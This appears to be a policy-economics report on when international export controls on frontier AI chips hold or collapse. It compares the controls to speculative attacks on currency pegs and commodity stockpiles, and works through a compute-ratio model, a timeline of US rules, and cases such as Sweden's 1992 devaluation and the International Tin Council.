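# When international controls on frontier AI chips hold and when they collapse

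## Who controls access to frontier AI chips, and what it means for the controls to be stable

Frontier AI chips are the processors that companies use, tens of thousands at a time, to train and run the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence to send them to China, and it has repeatedly changed which chips, buyers and third countries the requirement covers. The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea also matter because their firms make the chips or the machines and materials used to produce them. The rules, licences and agreements among these states form an access regime, which determines who may obtain frontier AI chips, how many and on what terms. The United States is the regime's sponsor because it leads the regime and bears most of the cost of enforcing it. The main target is China, along with companies headquartered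 there.

### What the chips do and who makes them

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts its training data well. Nearly all of that work is multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, and a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do many of these operations at once. Engineers first designed such chips, called graphics processing units (GPUs), to draw images. Researchers began training neural networks on them around 2010.

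One chip is far too slow to train a frontier model. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a unit of computing power ("H100-equivalents"), performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A training run of 10^26 operations would take a single H100 more than 3,000 years. Fifty thousand H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would take about two months. Serving the model to users then takes more chips, because each running copy needs its own hardware.

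This need for hardware gives governments a means of control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares computing power, or compute, with the other technical inputs to AI. Anyone can copy a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model, but a chip is a physical object, so a seller can refuse to hand it over, and an official can count chips and add up their performance. Large clusters are also hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates, partly from satellite images and a model of the cooling equipment, that one site in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. Above all, very few firms can make the chips.

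Natalucci and Rebucci (2026), in *Chips & tokens at the fault lines*, map the chain of production. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design the leading AI chips but own no factories to make them. Two other US firms, Synopsys and Cadence, supply nearly all the specialised software needed to design any modern chip. Factories print the circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength to draw very small features. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that do this, and it depends on two German suppliers, Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers. Japanese firms lead in silicon wafers, materials and much of the other processing equipment. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's leading-edge logic chips, the kind that calculate. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix dominate memory, including the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside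 an AI processor and feeds it data.

Several of these stages are chokepoints, meaning they have so few producers that those producers can cut others off. But the chokepoints are spread over half a dozen countries, and the sponsor owns only some of them. Washington can ration frontier chips only as long as the Dutch, Japanese, Taiwanese and Korean governments and firms cooperate, willingly or under pressure.

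Control over production also does not give control over use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that export controls assume someone can verify who uses a chip after the sale, detect its diversion through a third country, and stop a barred customer from renting the same capacity online. The controls don't provide any of these abilities. Satellites can spot a cluster of 80,000 chips but not a few crates of chips in a warehouse.

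### The legal tools

The basic instrument is the licence requirement. Anyone who wants to ship an item on the US list of controlled goods to a covered destination must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that publishes the list and writes and enforces export controls. BIS classifies AI chips by "total processing performance", or TPP, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a chip falls into the strictest class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance per square millimetre is high enough. An H100 scores about 15,800. The density test stops a designer from avoiding the strictest class by splitting one powerful chip into several weaker ones.

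How BIS reviews license applications matters as much as the license requirement itself. It can presume approval, presume denial, or judge each application case by case. Changing the review policy can open or close a market without changing the list of controlled goods. In January 2026, for example, BIS moved applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China from presumptive denial to case-by-case review, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

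A second tool, the Entity List, names foreign companies and people that the US government regards as a risk, and exporters need a licence to supply them. A listed company can weaken this control by moving parts of its business into a company that is not listed. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the example of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, which sold its phone business Honor to a government consortium in November 2020 and reportedly moved research teams and technology into it. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed buying from US firms.

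The furthest-reaching tool is the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. For example, if a distributor ships an AI chip from TSMC's factory in Taiwan to Shanghai, the shipment needs a licence from Washington even though the chip never enters the United States, because it was designed with American software and made with American tools. BIS applied the rule to Huawei's chip suppliers in 2020 and later extended it to AI chips in general. The rule reaches so far because, as Natalucci and Rebucci point out, every modern chip depends at some stage on US design software or manufacturing tools. That is true of today's factories, but a supply chain without American technology would fall outside the rule.

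BIS has also pushed some of the checking onto the factories. Under a due-diligence rule of January 2025, a fabricator must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how BIS has since narrowed the ways of showing it. BIS is not always the real author of its rules, either. According to Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote that one. ("Super Intelligence", or SI, is the US government's official term for AI since Executive Order 14434.)

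### The rules from 2022 to 2026

Much of the early history of the controls consists of BIS setting performance thresholds and Nvidia designing chips to stay under them. The first controls, in October 2022, covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, with the speed of the links between chips cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. A year later, BIS revised the thresholds to cover those chips too, and Nvidia responded with the H20.

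The controls also extended to more countries. Winter-Levy (2025), in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*, recounts that officials feared Chinese institutions were renting chips abroad or building data centres there through shell companies, so the 2023 rules also required licences for buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, count four more far-reaching updates in the last months of the Biden administration. By mid-2026 licensing also applied to AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, describe an order requiring the developer Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

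The last entry in the table is based on the text of the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

| Date | Measure | Direction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First China-wide controls on advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them | Tighter | Congressional Research Service |
| October 2023 | New thresholds catch the A800 and H800; more countries need licences | Tighter | Winter-Levy |
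| 2 December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory; 140 firms join the Entity List; wider foreign direct product rule | Tighter | Allen and Goldston |
| January 2025 | Due-diligence rule for chip factories | Tighter | Morrison Foerster |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing in three tiers | Tighter | Winter-Levy |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell the H20 to China | Tighter | Congressional Research Service |
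| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| August 2025 | BIS approves H20 and AMD MI308 sales to China, with 15 percent of proceeds for the US government | Looser | Congressional Research Service |
| 29 September 2025 | Affiliates Rule extends the Entity List to firms at least half owned by a listed one | Tighter, then suspended within weeks | Natalucci and Rebucci |
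| 15 January 2026 | Case-by-case review for H200-class chips bound for China | Looser | Pillsbury |
| June 2026 | Licences for foreign access to two Anthropic models | Tighter | Woodward and Rogoyski |
| 19 November 2026 | Licences for data centres that rent significant compute to Chinese-headquartered firms, and for chips to five more countries; rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule | Mostly tighter | Bureau of Industry and Security |

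Morrison Foerster's lawyers see a clear long-term trend towards broader controls, "albeit in fits and starts". The record up to April 2025 supports this. Since then, the United States has loosened or suspended controls about as often as it has tightened them, so extending the earlier trend would have produced a poor forecast.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Most of these measures deny chips to particular buyers. On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration released the AI Diffusion Rule, which set out a ration for nearly every country. It is the only explicit scheme of that kind so far.

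It grew out of frustration with negotiating one deal at a time. Winter-Levy writes that before the Emirati company G42 could buy Nvidia chips, it had to shed its Chinese investments, remove its Huawei equipment and take Microsoft as a partner, and that the talks lasted months. Officials wanted a standard procedure instead, and they sorted countries into three tiers.

The first tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies based there could import essentially as many chips as they liked. The presumption of denial stayed in place for the bottom tier, which consisted of Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed states that includes China and Russia. All other countries, including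 India and more than half of NATO's members, were in the middle tier.

Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* gives the legal limit for each middle-tier country as 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. India had the same cap as the smallest state in the tier. BIS would presume approval up to the cap and denial beyond it. A government could double its cap by aligning its export controls and technology security with Washington's.

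Three routes led around the cap:

- Small orders, up to about 1,700 advanced GPUs a year for one buyer, needed no licence and did not count.
- A company based in a first-tier country could become a "universal" trusted buyer and build data centres almost anywhere, provided it kept no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the first tier and no more than 7 percent in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs at home.
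- A company based in the middle tier could become a "national" trusted buyer, if it met the same security standards. White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts its allowance at up to 320,000 advanced GPUs over two years.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that chips sold to trusted buyers did not count toward a country's cap. A middle-tier country with a single national trusted buyer could therefore have received about 370,000 GPUs, more than seven times the cap. The cap mainly gave buyers a reason to accept American security terms, since it made buying chips harder for those who refused.

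The AI diffusion rule was meant to keep middle-tier users below the frontier. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) quotes the rule's reasoning that these users could develop "any AI models short of the frontier". Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that the rule also had a commercial aim, to tie other countries to American AI infrastructure before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative. The rule also covered model weights, the learned parameters of a trained model, if the developer kept them private and had used 10^26 or more operations in training. No model at the time met that threshold, and models whose weights anyone could download were exempt.

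Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule. Their best argument was that caps and paperwork would lead most of the world to buy from Huawei. The administration replied that China could not yet meet its own demand and had few advanced chips to export, and the evidence in early 2025 supported this. The Trump administration still announced in May 2025, the month compliance was due to begin on the 15th, that it would drop the rule. BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026 and, Morrison Foerster notes, kept one licence exception and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. Because the caps never limited any buyer's purchases, the episode is good evidence of how much political support worldwide rationing had, but it can't show whether rationing would have worked.

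### What it means for the controls to be stable

For eighteen months, then, the AI Diffusion Rule, the most ambitious chip rule ever written, remained in the US regulations but had no force. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* explained that, at the start of that period, exporters faced an unchanged legal text that enforcement officials had been told to ignore. Whether a rule is still on the books is therefore a poor measure of whether a control holds. A rule can also lose its effect while officials enforce it in good faith, if the target finds another source of chips.

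In this report, a regime is stable when its members prefer to keep enforcing it and it still achieves its purpose.

Under the first test, a member keeps enforcing the controls as long as the value it places on keeping the target short of compute, plus the penalty the sponsor would impose for breaking ranks, outweighs its firms' lost sales, the cost of enforcement, and any retaliation. The sponsor faces no such penalty, because no other state stands ready to punish it for giving up. Its commitment depends on its own estimate of gains and losses, which a new president or a trade negotiation can change quickly.

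The second test needs a measure of effect. A natural one is the compute ratio, the target's total compute divided by the sponsor's:

compute ratio = (domestic + licensed + smuggled + rented) / sponsor's total

The four terms in the numerator are the chips the target makes itself, those it buys with permission, those it obtains illegally, and those located in other countries that it uses remotely. If the controls are meant to preserve a lead, they work as long as the ratio stays below the level the sponsor considers safe.

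Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. That puts the ratio of Chinese to American compute at about 0.14. But the report counts chips by location, so a server in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents does not count as Chinese. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by owner but leaves out smuggled chips, which by Epoch's median estimate made up about a third of China's total compute at the end of 2025. Any figure for the ratio is therefore very uncertain and probably too low.

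The ratio is also more useful to a sponsor that wants to stay ahead of the target than to one that wants to deny it a dangerous capability altogether. If both countries double their stock of chips every year, the ratio stays at 0.14, but after two years the target has four times the compute it began with. The sponsor has kept its relative lead but may have failed to deny the capability, especially since the capability also gets cheaper. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how controls can weaken without any change in policy as better hardware and algorithms make a given capability worth acquiring for more actors.

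The two tests affect each other. As the ratio rises, a partner government has less reason to give up sales for a policy that restricts little. If that government stops enforcing the controls, the ratio rises further. But this does not always happen, because a sponsor that sees its lead shrinking may tighten the rules out of alarm, as the United States did in 2023 and 2024.

A regime can fail in three ways, each of which increases different terms of the ratio. Under defection, a supplier or partner state breaks the agreed restrictions or quietly stops enforcing them, and the smuggled and rented terms grow. Under substitution, the target replaces restricted chips with its own, which increases the domestic term without breaking any rule. Under internal contradiction, the sponsor wants both to withhold chips for security and to sell them for revenue and influence, and the licensed term grows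 if it chooses to sell. These processes run at very different speeds. Domestic production can grow only as fast as factories do, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. A decision to license sales takes effect as soon as Nvidia can fill the orders.

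## How fixed exchange rates run out of reserves, and what the model says about chips

A policy that weakens slowly can still collapse in a day. Economists first explained this for governments that fix the price of a commodity by selling from a stockpile, and then for central banks that fix the value of a currency. The official stock shrinks for years, and then private buyers take all that is left at once. These models offer a way to estimate how long a margin lasts under chip controls, but much of what causes the final rush in them is absent from the chip market.

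### Fixing the price of gold

*Market Anticipations of Government Policies and the Price of Gold* (Salant and Henderson, 1978) considers a government that promises to sell gold at a fixed price to anyone who asks. Dentists, jewellers and electronics firms use up some gold every year, so the government's stock shrinks.

What happens next depends on what gold would cost if the government stopped selling. Private owners hold gold only if they expect its price to rise as fast as the rate of interest, since otherwise they could sell it and earn interest instead. So once the government stopped selling, the price would have to climb at the rate of interest until nobody wanted to buy any more. The less gold remains, the higher the price would start. At first this starting price is below the official price, so nobody wants the government's gold as an investment. Each year of sales raises the starting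 price, and when it reaches the official price, speculators buy all the gold the government has left.

Speculators can't do better by waiting. If they all waited until the last ounce was sold, the price would jump overnight, and anyone who had bought the evening before would make a large profit. Each speculator therefore tries to buy slightly before the others, which moves the attack back to the date when it no longer causes a price jump. Salant (1980), in *The Vulnerability of Price Stabilization Schemes to Speculative Attack*, makes the same argument for oil. He writes that such attacks, though often regarded as bizarre, are an entirely rational response to the government's offer, and that speculators had already attacked official stocks of gold, silver and tin. A larger stockpile delays the attack but does not prevent it.

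### From gold to currencies

A central bank with a fixed exchange rate similarly promises to exchange its own currency for foreign currency at a set price, called the peg. Its reserves are the foreign currency it holds for that purpose. Krugman (1979), in *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises*, applied the argument about gold to currencies. According to *Flood on Speculative Attacks*, he had visited the Federal Reserve soon after Salant and Henderson drafted their model there. In Krugman's model, reserves decline gradually until a speculative attack suddenly removes the rest, generally well before the gradual decline would have used them up.

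Flood and Garber (1991), in *Los regimenes de tipo de cambio que se colapsan*, the Spanish translation of a paper from 1984, reduce the model to a few linear equations. The trouble begins with a government that spends more than it raises in taxes. The central bank covers the gap by creating money, m units a year. The total amount of money, M, equals the reserves, R, plus the central bank's lending at home, D. The public wants to hold

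M = b × S − a × (yearly change in S)

where S is the price of one unit of foreign currency, so that a rise in S means the home currency is losing value. When S rises, goods cost more and people need more money to buy them, which is what b measures. But if people expect the currency to go on losing value, domestic interest rates rise and holding cash becomes expensive, so they hold less of it. The size of that reaction is a. The ratio a/b, which comes out in years, expresses the interest sensitivity of money demand.

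As long as the peg holds, the exchange rate S is constant and the public wants a constant amount of money. When the central bank creates 10 new units, people have 10 more than they want and exchange them for foreign currency. Reserves therefore fall each year by m, the amount of new money. If reserves R start at 100 and m is 10, they would last ten years.

To find the date of the attack, Flood and Garber use the shadow exchange rate. This is the rate at which the currency would trade if speculators bought all the reserves today and the central bank let the price float. With no reserves left, M equals D. Money then grows by m a year, and S rises by m/b a year. Putting both into the equation for money demand gives

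shadow rate = D/b + a × m/b²

Speculators attack when the shadow rate equals the peg. If they bought the reserves earlier, they would pay the official price for foreign currency that was about to become cheaper. If they waited longer, a competitor would get there first. Setting the two rates equal and solving for reserves shows that m × a/b remain at that moment, so the date of collapse is

T = R/m − a/b

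If a/b is 3, the attack comes in year seven and uses up the last 30 units of reserves at once. The table shows this example with a peg of 1.00, domestic lending that starts at 100, b = 200 and a = 600.

| Year | Reserves if nobody attacks | Shadow exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 60 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 30 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.15 |

If speculators did nothing until year ten, the price of foreign currency would jump by 15 percent overnight, and they compete for that profit. The figure of 30 is how much less money the public wants to hold once the currency floats and starts to lose 5 percent of its value a year (600 × 0.05 = 30). People exchange those 30 units for the central bank's last reserves.

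The collapse date moves indefinitely further into the future as m approaches zero, because a central bank that creates no extra money loses no reserves. But Flood and Garber add that if speculators expect the floating currency to fall merely because they expect others to sell it, the attack comes earlier, is larger, and can break even a peg that was losing no reserves. In a second version of the model, domestic lending grows by random amounts, so nobody knows the collapse date in advance. The forward price of the currency, which traders agree today for later delivery, then falls below the peg while the peg still holds. This discount is what traders charge for the risk of collapse, and it gives some warning.

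### How central banks defend a peg

Real central banks have defences that this model leaves out, the simplest of which is borrowing. *Speculative Attack and the External Constraint in a Maximizing Model* (Obstfeld, 1984) points out that a central bank can usually borrow foreign currency, whereas a government can't borrow gold that is no longer in the ground. In Obstfeld's model, reserves can fall below zero and keep falling, provided that the government can tax its citizens to service the debt and that domestic lending grows at a rate below the world interest rate. The size of the initial reserves then doesn't affect whether the peg must fail.

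A central bank can also make the attack expensive. *Economic Models of Speculative Attacks and the Drachma Crisis of May 1994* (Flood and Kramer, 1996) describes how Greece did this. Greece was about to lift its last controls on short-term capital movements, and traders expected a devaluation to follow. The Bank of Greece spent about $1 billion, a quarter of its liquid reserves, in one week. It then raised its overnight penalty rate to 185 percent. Speculators had to borrow the drachmas they sold, and at such rates only a very steep fall in the currency would have covered the interest. By mid-June the drachma had more than recovered its losses against the dollar.

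Flood, Garber and Kramer (1995), in *Collapsing Exchange Rate Regimes*, raise a problem with the standard model. In the model, the country's money supply shrinks when speculators exchange money for reserves. In practice, central banks usually replace that money, which economists call sterilising the attack. In the example above, a bank that did this would face a shadow rate of 1.15 from the first day, so speculators should attack at once and no such peg should last a week. Since pegs do last, often for years, the formula is a poor guide to when they will collapse. The reasoning behind it is more reliable. When people can claim a shrinking stock at a fixed price, and can see that the price will not hold, they have good reason to claim it early.

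### The International Tin Council

Salant and Henderson wrote in 1978 that proposals to stabilise the prices of certain metals with official stocks seemed "destined to fail". They had in mind a government that sells its stock to keep a price down. The International Tin Council, which producing and consuming governments had run since 1956, was instead buying tin to keep the price up, and it failed in 1985 when it ran out of money.

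Mallory (1990) traces the loss in *Conduct Unbecoming*. In 1981 the world consumed only 85 percent as much tin as it produced, but the Council still raised the price range it was defending. It bought more than 51,000 tonnes in 1982 alone and made its producing members cut their exports by almost 40 percent for three years. But Brazil, which was not a member, increased its exports by more than half in 1984, to over a tenth of the world total. Smugglers in Southeast Asia put a similar amount on the market. The United States, which had left the agreement in 1982, kept selling from its strategic stockpile. The World Bank notes that the high price made the problem worse by encouraging users to find substitutes and new producers to start mining.

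Exchange rates then made the price floor more expensive to defend. The Council set the floor in Malaysian ringgits, which followed the US dollar, and did most of its borrowing in pounds. As the dollar strengthened, the floor rose from about £7,000 a tonne in July 1982 to more than £10,000 in early 1985. When the pound recovered that spring, the tin the Council had pledged to its banks was worth less in pounds, and the banks asked for more collateral. The Council could have lowered the floor, but Malaysia alone had enough votes to block a cut.

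Officials at the Bank of England had been worried about the Council since early 1984, and a few brokers had stopped accepting its business. Most creditors could not work out how exposed it was, because it kept the details of its trading from the public and even from its own members. By October 1985 the Council had run out of cash. It had borrowed over £900 million, according to McFadden's *The Collapse of Tin*. Its bankers froze its credit, and on 24 October it stopped buying tin. The price fell by a third within weeks and kept falling. The member governments denied that the debts were theirs, and a rescue plan failed the following March when Indonesia and Thailand refused to join it.

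The tin agreement followed the pattern Krugman described, with years of gradual loss and then a sudden stop. However, lenders caused this stop by withdrawing credit, and no speculator had to buy up a stockpile. Secrecy probably gave the Council some more time and made its eventual losses larger. *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement (1986)* concludes that such agreements survive only if they set realistic prices and control a high proportion of production.

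Production of frontier chips looks much easier to control than production of tin was. Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's, whereas Brazil alone already supplied a tenth of the world's tin exports. But outsiders can grow quickly when a cartel keeps its own members' output off the market. According to Mallory's figures, Brazil mined about 6,600 tonnes of tin in 1979 and 44,000 in 1988. China is unlikely to expand chip production as fast, because building a factory for advanced chips is far harder than opening a tin mine, but it has the same incentive to expand.

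### The same calculation for chips

No economist appears to have applied the reserve model to chip controls, so the adaptation below is new and untested. The counterpart of reserves is the sponsor's margin. It is the distance between the current compute ratio, q, and q*, the ratio at which the controls no longer serve their purpose. If the target's compute grows faster than the sponsor's, the ratio rises at the difference between the two growth rates, and the margin lasts

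T = ln(q*/q) / (target's growth rate − sponsor's growth rate)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the target has a tenth of the sponsor's compute, the controls lose their purpose when it has half, and its compute grows 20 percentage points a year faster. The margin then lasts ln(5)/0.20, or about 8 years. If the target starts with a fifth of the sponsor's compute, the margin lasts only about 4.6 years. If the target's compute grows no faster than the sponsor's, the margin lasts indefinitely, just as a peg does when the central bank creates no extra money.

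The table gives the number of years for other starting points and growth gaps, with q* held at 0.5. The middle row uses the ratio of 0.14 that follows from Epoch AI's count of chips by location.

| Compute ratio today | Gap of 10 points | Gap of 20 points | Gap of 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 16.1 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.14 | 12.7 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 0.20 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Halving the growth gap doubles the time, while halving the starting ratio adds a fixed number of years (3.5 for a 20-point gap). A sponsor that expects to need the controls for a long time should therefore care most about the growth gap, which depends largely on how fast Chinese factories can expand.

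A one-off decision can also shorten the time the sponsor has left. If Washington licensed the sale of chips equal to 6 percent of all American compute, the ratio would rise from 0.14 to 0.20, and with a 20-point gap the sponsor would lose 1.8 of its 6.4 years as soon as the chips arrived. The 0.14 figure is probably too low. If the true ratio is already 0.20, a sponsor relying on 0.14 would overestimate its remaining time by the same 1.8 years.

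The growth rates in the formula are continuously compounded, which makes a large difference when compute is growing as fast as it is now. If the sponsor's compute doubles every year and the target's multiplies by 2.2, the ratio of the target's compute to the sponsor's rises by 10 percent a year. The gap to enter in the formula is therefore ln(1.1), or 9.5 points, and the margin in the first example lasts 17 years. Subtracting the ordinary growth rates, 100 and 120 percent, would give a gap of 20 points and a margin that lasts 8 years.

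q* is the least certain number in the calculation, because a sponsor has no way to measure when its lead has become too small, whereas a central bank knows when its reserves have reached zero. Lowering q* from 0.5 to 0.3 shortens the 8 years in the first example to 5.5, and q* may itself fall as dangerous capabilities need less compute.

### Where the likeness fails

The formula for chips has no term like a/b, the three years by which speculators shorten the life of the peg. Speculators can do this because the central bank has promised to exchange money for reserves on demand. The US government has made no such promise about its lead in compute. The target has to acquire actual chips, which takes time, so the margin should shrink gradually, without a final attack. The closest equivalent to an attack would be several supplier states deciding together that the controls were finished.

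Chip buyers also rush, but they do so before a control tightens, not before it collapses. A speculator buys foreign currency before a peg collapses because that currency is about to become more expensive. A Chinese company that expects the United States to lift a control has reason to wait, since it will soon be able to buy better chips legally. If it expects a new control, it buys what it can. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and a number of Chinese start-ups had been stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory since early that year because they expected the United States to restrict it. One source said that China had accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of the year. BIS announced the restriction on 2 December, so the companies had most of a year to prepare. The sources were anonymous, however, and the revenue figure does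 not separate stockpiled memory from memory that the buyers needed at once.

Factory output limits the size of such a rush, because a buyer of memory can take only what the manufacturer can deliver, whereas speculators can drain a central bank's reserves in an afternoon. A company that doubles its usual purchases during ten months of warning ends up with ten months of extra supply. The harm from a slow rule is therefore roughly proportional to the delay. A sponsor can reduce that harm by announcing a control and putting it into force on the same day, but this is difficult if it must first negotiate with the governments whose companies make the product.

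A stockpile of chips also loses value in a way that foreign currency does not, because chips fail and newer ones outperform them. If the performance of new chips doubles every two years, in four years a chip bought today will do a quarter of the work of a new one. If a fifth of the target's chips drop out of use each year, it must replace that fifth before its total compute can grow. This helps the sponsor, whose own companies can replace their old chips freely. It helps less if the target uses its chips for an important training run while they are still good, because the target keeps the trained model after the chips are obsolete.

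The sponsor can also replenish its lead. A central bank has to earn or borrow its reserves, while American companies lower the compute ratio whenever they build data centres faster than their Chinese rivals. Salant's work gives a reason not to rely on this too heavily. He extended his model to a crop whose random harvest refills the stocks each year, and set the official price so that people consumed exactly the average harvest. The official stock then has no tendency to shrink, but speculators still almost certainly attack it repeatedly, however large it was at the start, because enough bad harvests eventually occur close together.

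A compute ratio with no trend but large random movements would also cross any limit, given enough time. A surge in smuggling, a generous licensing decision or a delay in American construction could each push it up. The margin lasts indefinitely only if growth is smooth or the sponsor is pulling ahead. Even a sponsor that is pulling ahead runs some risk. For a random walk, the standard formula for the chance of ever reaching the limit is exp(−2dL/s²), where d is the sponsor's average advantage in growth, L is ln(q*/q) and s is the typical size of a year's shock. With an advantage of 5 points a year, shocks of 30 percent and a limit of 0.5, a ratio that starts at 0.1 has about a 17 percent chance of ever reaching the limit, and one that starts at 0.2 has about a 36 percent chance.

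A central bank with no reserves and no credit has to let its currency float, but crossing the limit does not force the sponsor of chip controls to do anything. The United States could keep refusing licences when the ratio was 0.5, or 1, and it could also drop the controls tomorrow with its margin intact. Chip controls therefore only partly fit the first-generation models described in *Balance Sheets, the Transfer Problem, and Financial Crises* (Krugman, 1999), where a budget deficit makes the collapse certain. They have at least as much in common with second-generation models, where a government decides whether its peg is still worth defending.

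## When the government that runs the controls stops wanting to defend them

Sweden gave up its fixed exchange rate on 19 November 1992, before it had used every defence available. *The Logic of Currency Crises* (Obstfeld, 1994) argues that a shortage of reserves explains little about such cases. A rich country can borrow foreign currency, raise interest rates or cut public spending, and any of these may save the fixed rate if the government goes far enough. But they are all painful, so the government weighs the pain against the value it places on keeping the rate fixed.

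Sweden had fought much harder in September, when its central bank, the Riksbank, borrowed reserves and raised its overnight lending rate to 500 percent. Politicians agreed on spending cuts, and the attack stopped. When speculators returned in November, the bank raised rates only moderately, sold foreign currency worth more than 160 billion kronor in six days, and then let the krona float.

By then, defending the peg would do more economic damage and bring less benefit. Unemployment had jumped to 5.3 percent, from an average of 2.4 percent over the previous decade, and weak banks could not bear another spell of high interest rates. Sweden had kept the peg partly to show that it was ready to join the European Community, but this mattered less now that Britain and Italy had just left the Community's own exchange-rate system. Few investors had expected the collapse. According to Obstfeld's figures,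 someone who kept money in one-month krona deposits from June 1991 to December 1992 lost a little in German marks, while mark deposits paid almost 10 percent a year.

### How expectations can decide the outcome

Obstfeld had already published models, in 1986 and 1988, in which an attack on a currency provokes a change of policy that proves the attackers right. In the 1994 paper he derives that change from the government's own interests. One of his models has a government that owes money in its own currency. When the debt falls due, the government can raise taxes, or it can devalue and repay in money that is worth less. It dislikes both and chooses the mix that minimises

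loss = ½ × (tax rate)² + ½θ × (depreciation)²

where θ measures how much it dislikes depreciation compared with taxes. Lenders set the interest rate before the government chooses. If they expect little depreciation, they charge a low rate, and taxes can cover most of the debt. If they expect a lot, they charge a high rate, the debt grows, and the government has a stronger reason to devalue. Either expectation can turn out to be correct. Short-term debt makes the bad outcome more likely, because the government has to refinance it at the new rate. If the government could bind itself in advance, only one outcome would remain.

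A simpler example, with invented numbers, is circular in the same way. Suppose a currency peg is worth 6 to the government and costs h + 4x to defend, where h is the underlying hardship, such as unemployment, and x is the share of traders who act on the belief that the government will give up. The government defends the peg if the cost is at most 6.

| Hardship (h) | Cost if nobody expects exit | Cost if everybody does | Result |
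|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | The peg survives |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | It falls if more than 75 percent expect exit |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | It falls if more than 25 percent expect exit |
| 7 | 7 | 11 | It falls |

When h is below 2, the peg survives whatever traders expect, and when h is above 6, it falls even if everyone trusts it. Between 2 and 6, the outcome depends on what traders expect. This range shifts down when the peg becomes less valuable. If the benefit drops from 6 to 4, as it may have for Sweden after Britain left, the range runs from 0 to 4. A peg with a hardship of 1, which was safe before, now depends on what traders believe, and one with a hardship of 5 falls whatever they believe.

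In a 1996 paper, Obstfeld showed the same three zones in a game between two traders, each with enough money to buy 6 units of reserves. If the central bank has 20 units, the traders can't break the peg. If it has 6, either of them can break it alone. If it has 10, they can break it only by attacking together, so each attacks only if the other is likely to.

This theory does not predict which expectation will prevail. Morris and Shin (1998) showed that it can give a single answer if nobody knows h exactly and each trader has a slightly different private estimate of it. Traders whose estimate is well above 6 sell whatever the others do. Those with estimates just under 6 therefore expect many sellers and sell too, which persuades traders with slightly lower estimates to do the same. The same reasoning works upwards from 2, where traders are sure that the peg will hold. The two chains meet at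 one value of h, and the peg falls if the true hardship is above it.

In the example, this tipping point is 2 + 4p, where p is the chance of success a trader needs to break even. A trader whose estimate is exactly at the tipping point can't tell whether most others have higher or lower estimates, so they treat every value of x between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If a successful bet earns as much as a failed one loses, p is one half and the peg falls once h passes 4. If a failed bet loses three times as much as a successful one earns, the tipping point rises to 5. A government can therefore make its peg safer by making speculation more expensive, as Greece did in 1994 with its 185 percent interest rate. But the result holds only if traders rely mainly on their private information. If they all watch the same public announcement, they may again all expect exit or all expect a defence.

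### The equivalents in chip controls

For chip controls, the benefit is the value the US government places on its lead in compute. The hardship is American firms' lost sales, the lobbying that follows, and whatever China offers or threatens in trade talks. The expectations are those of allied governments, chipmakers and Chinese negotiators about whether a rule will last.

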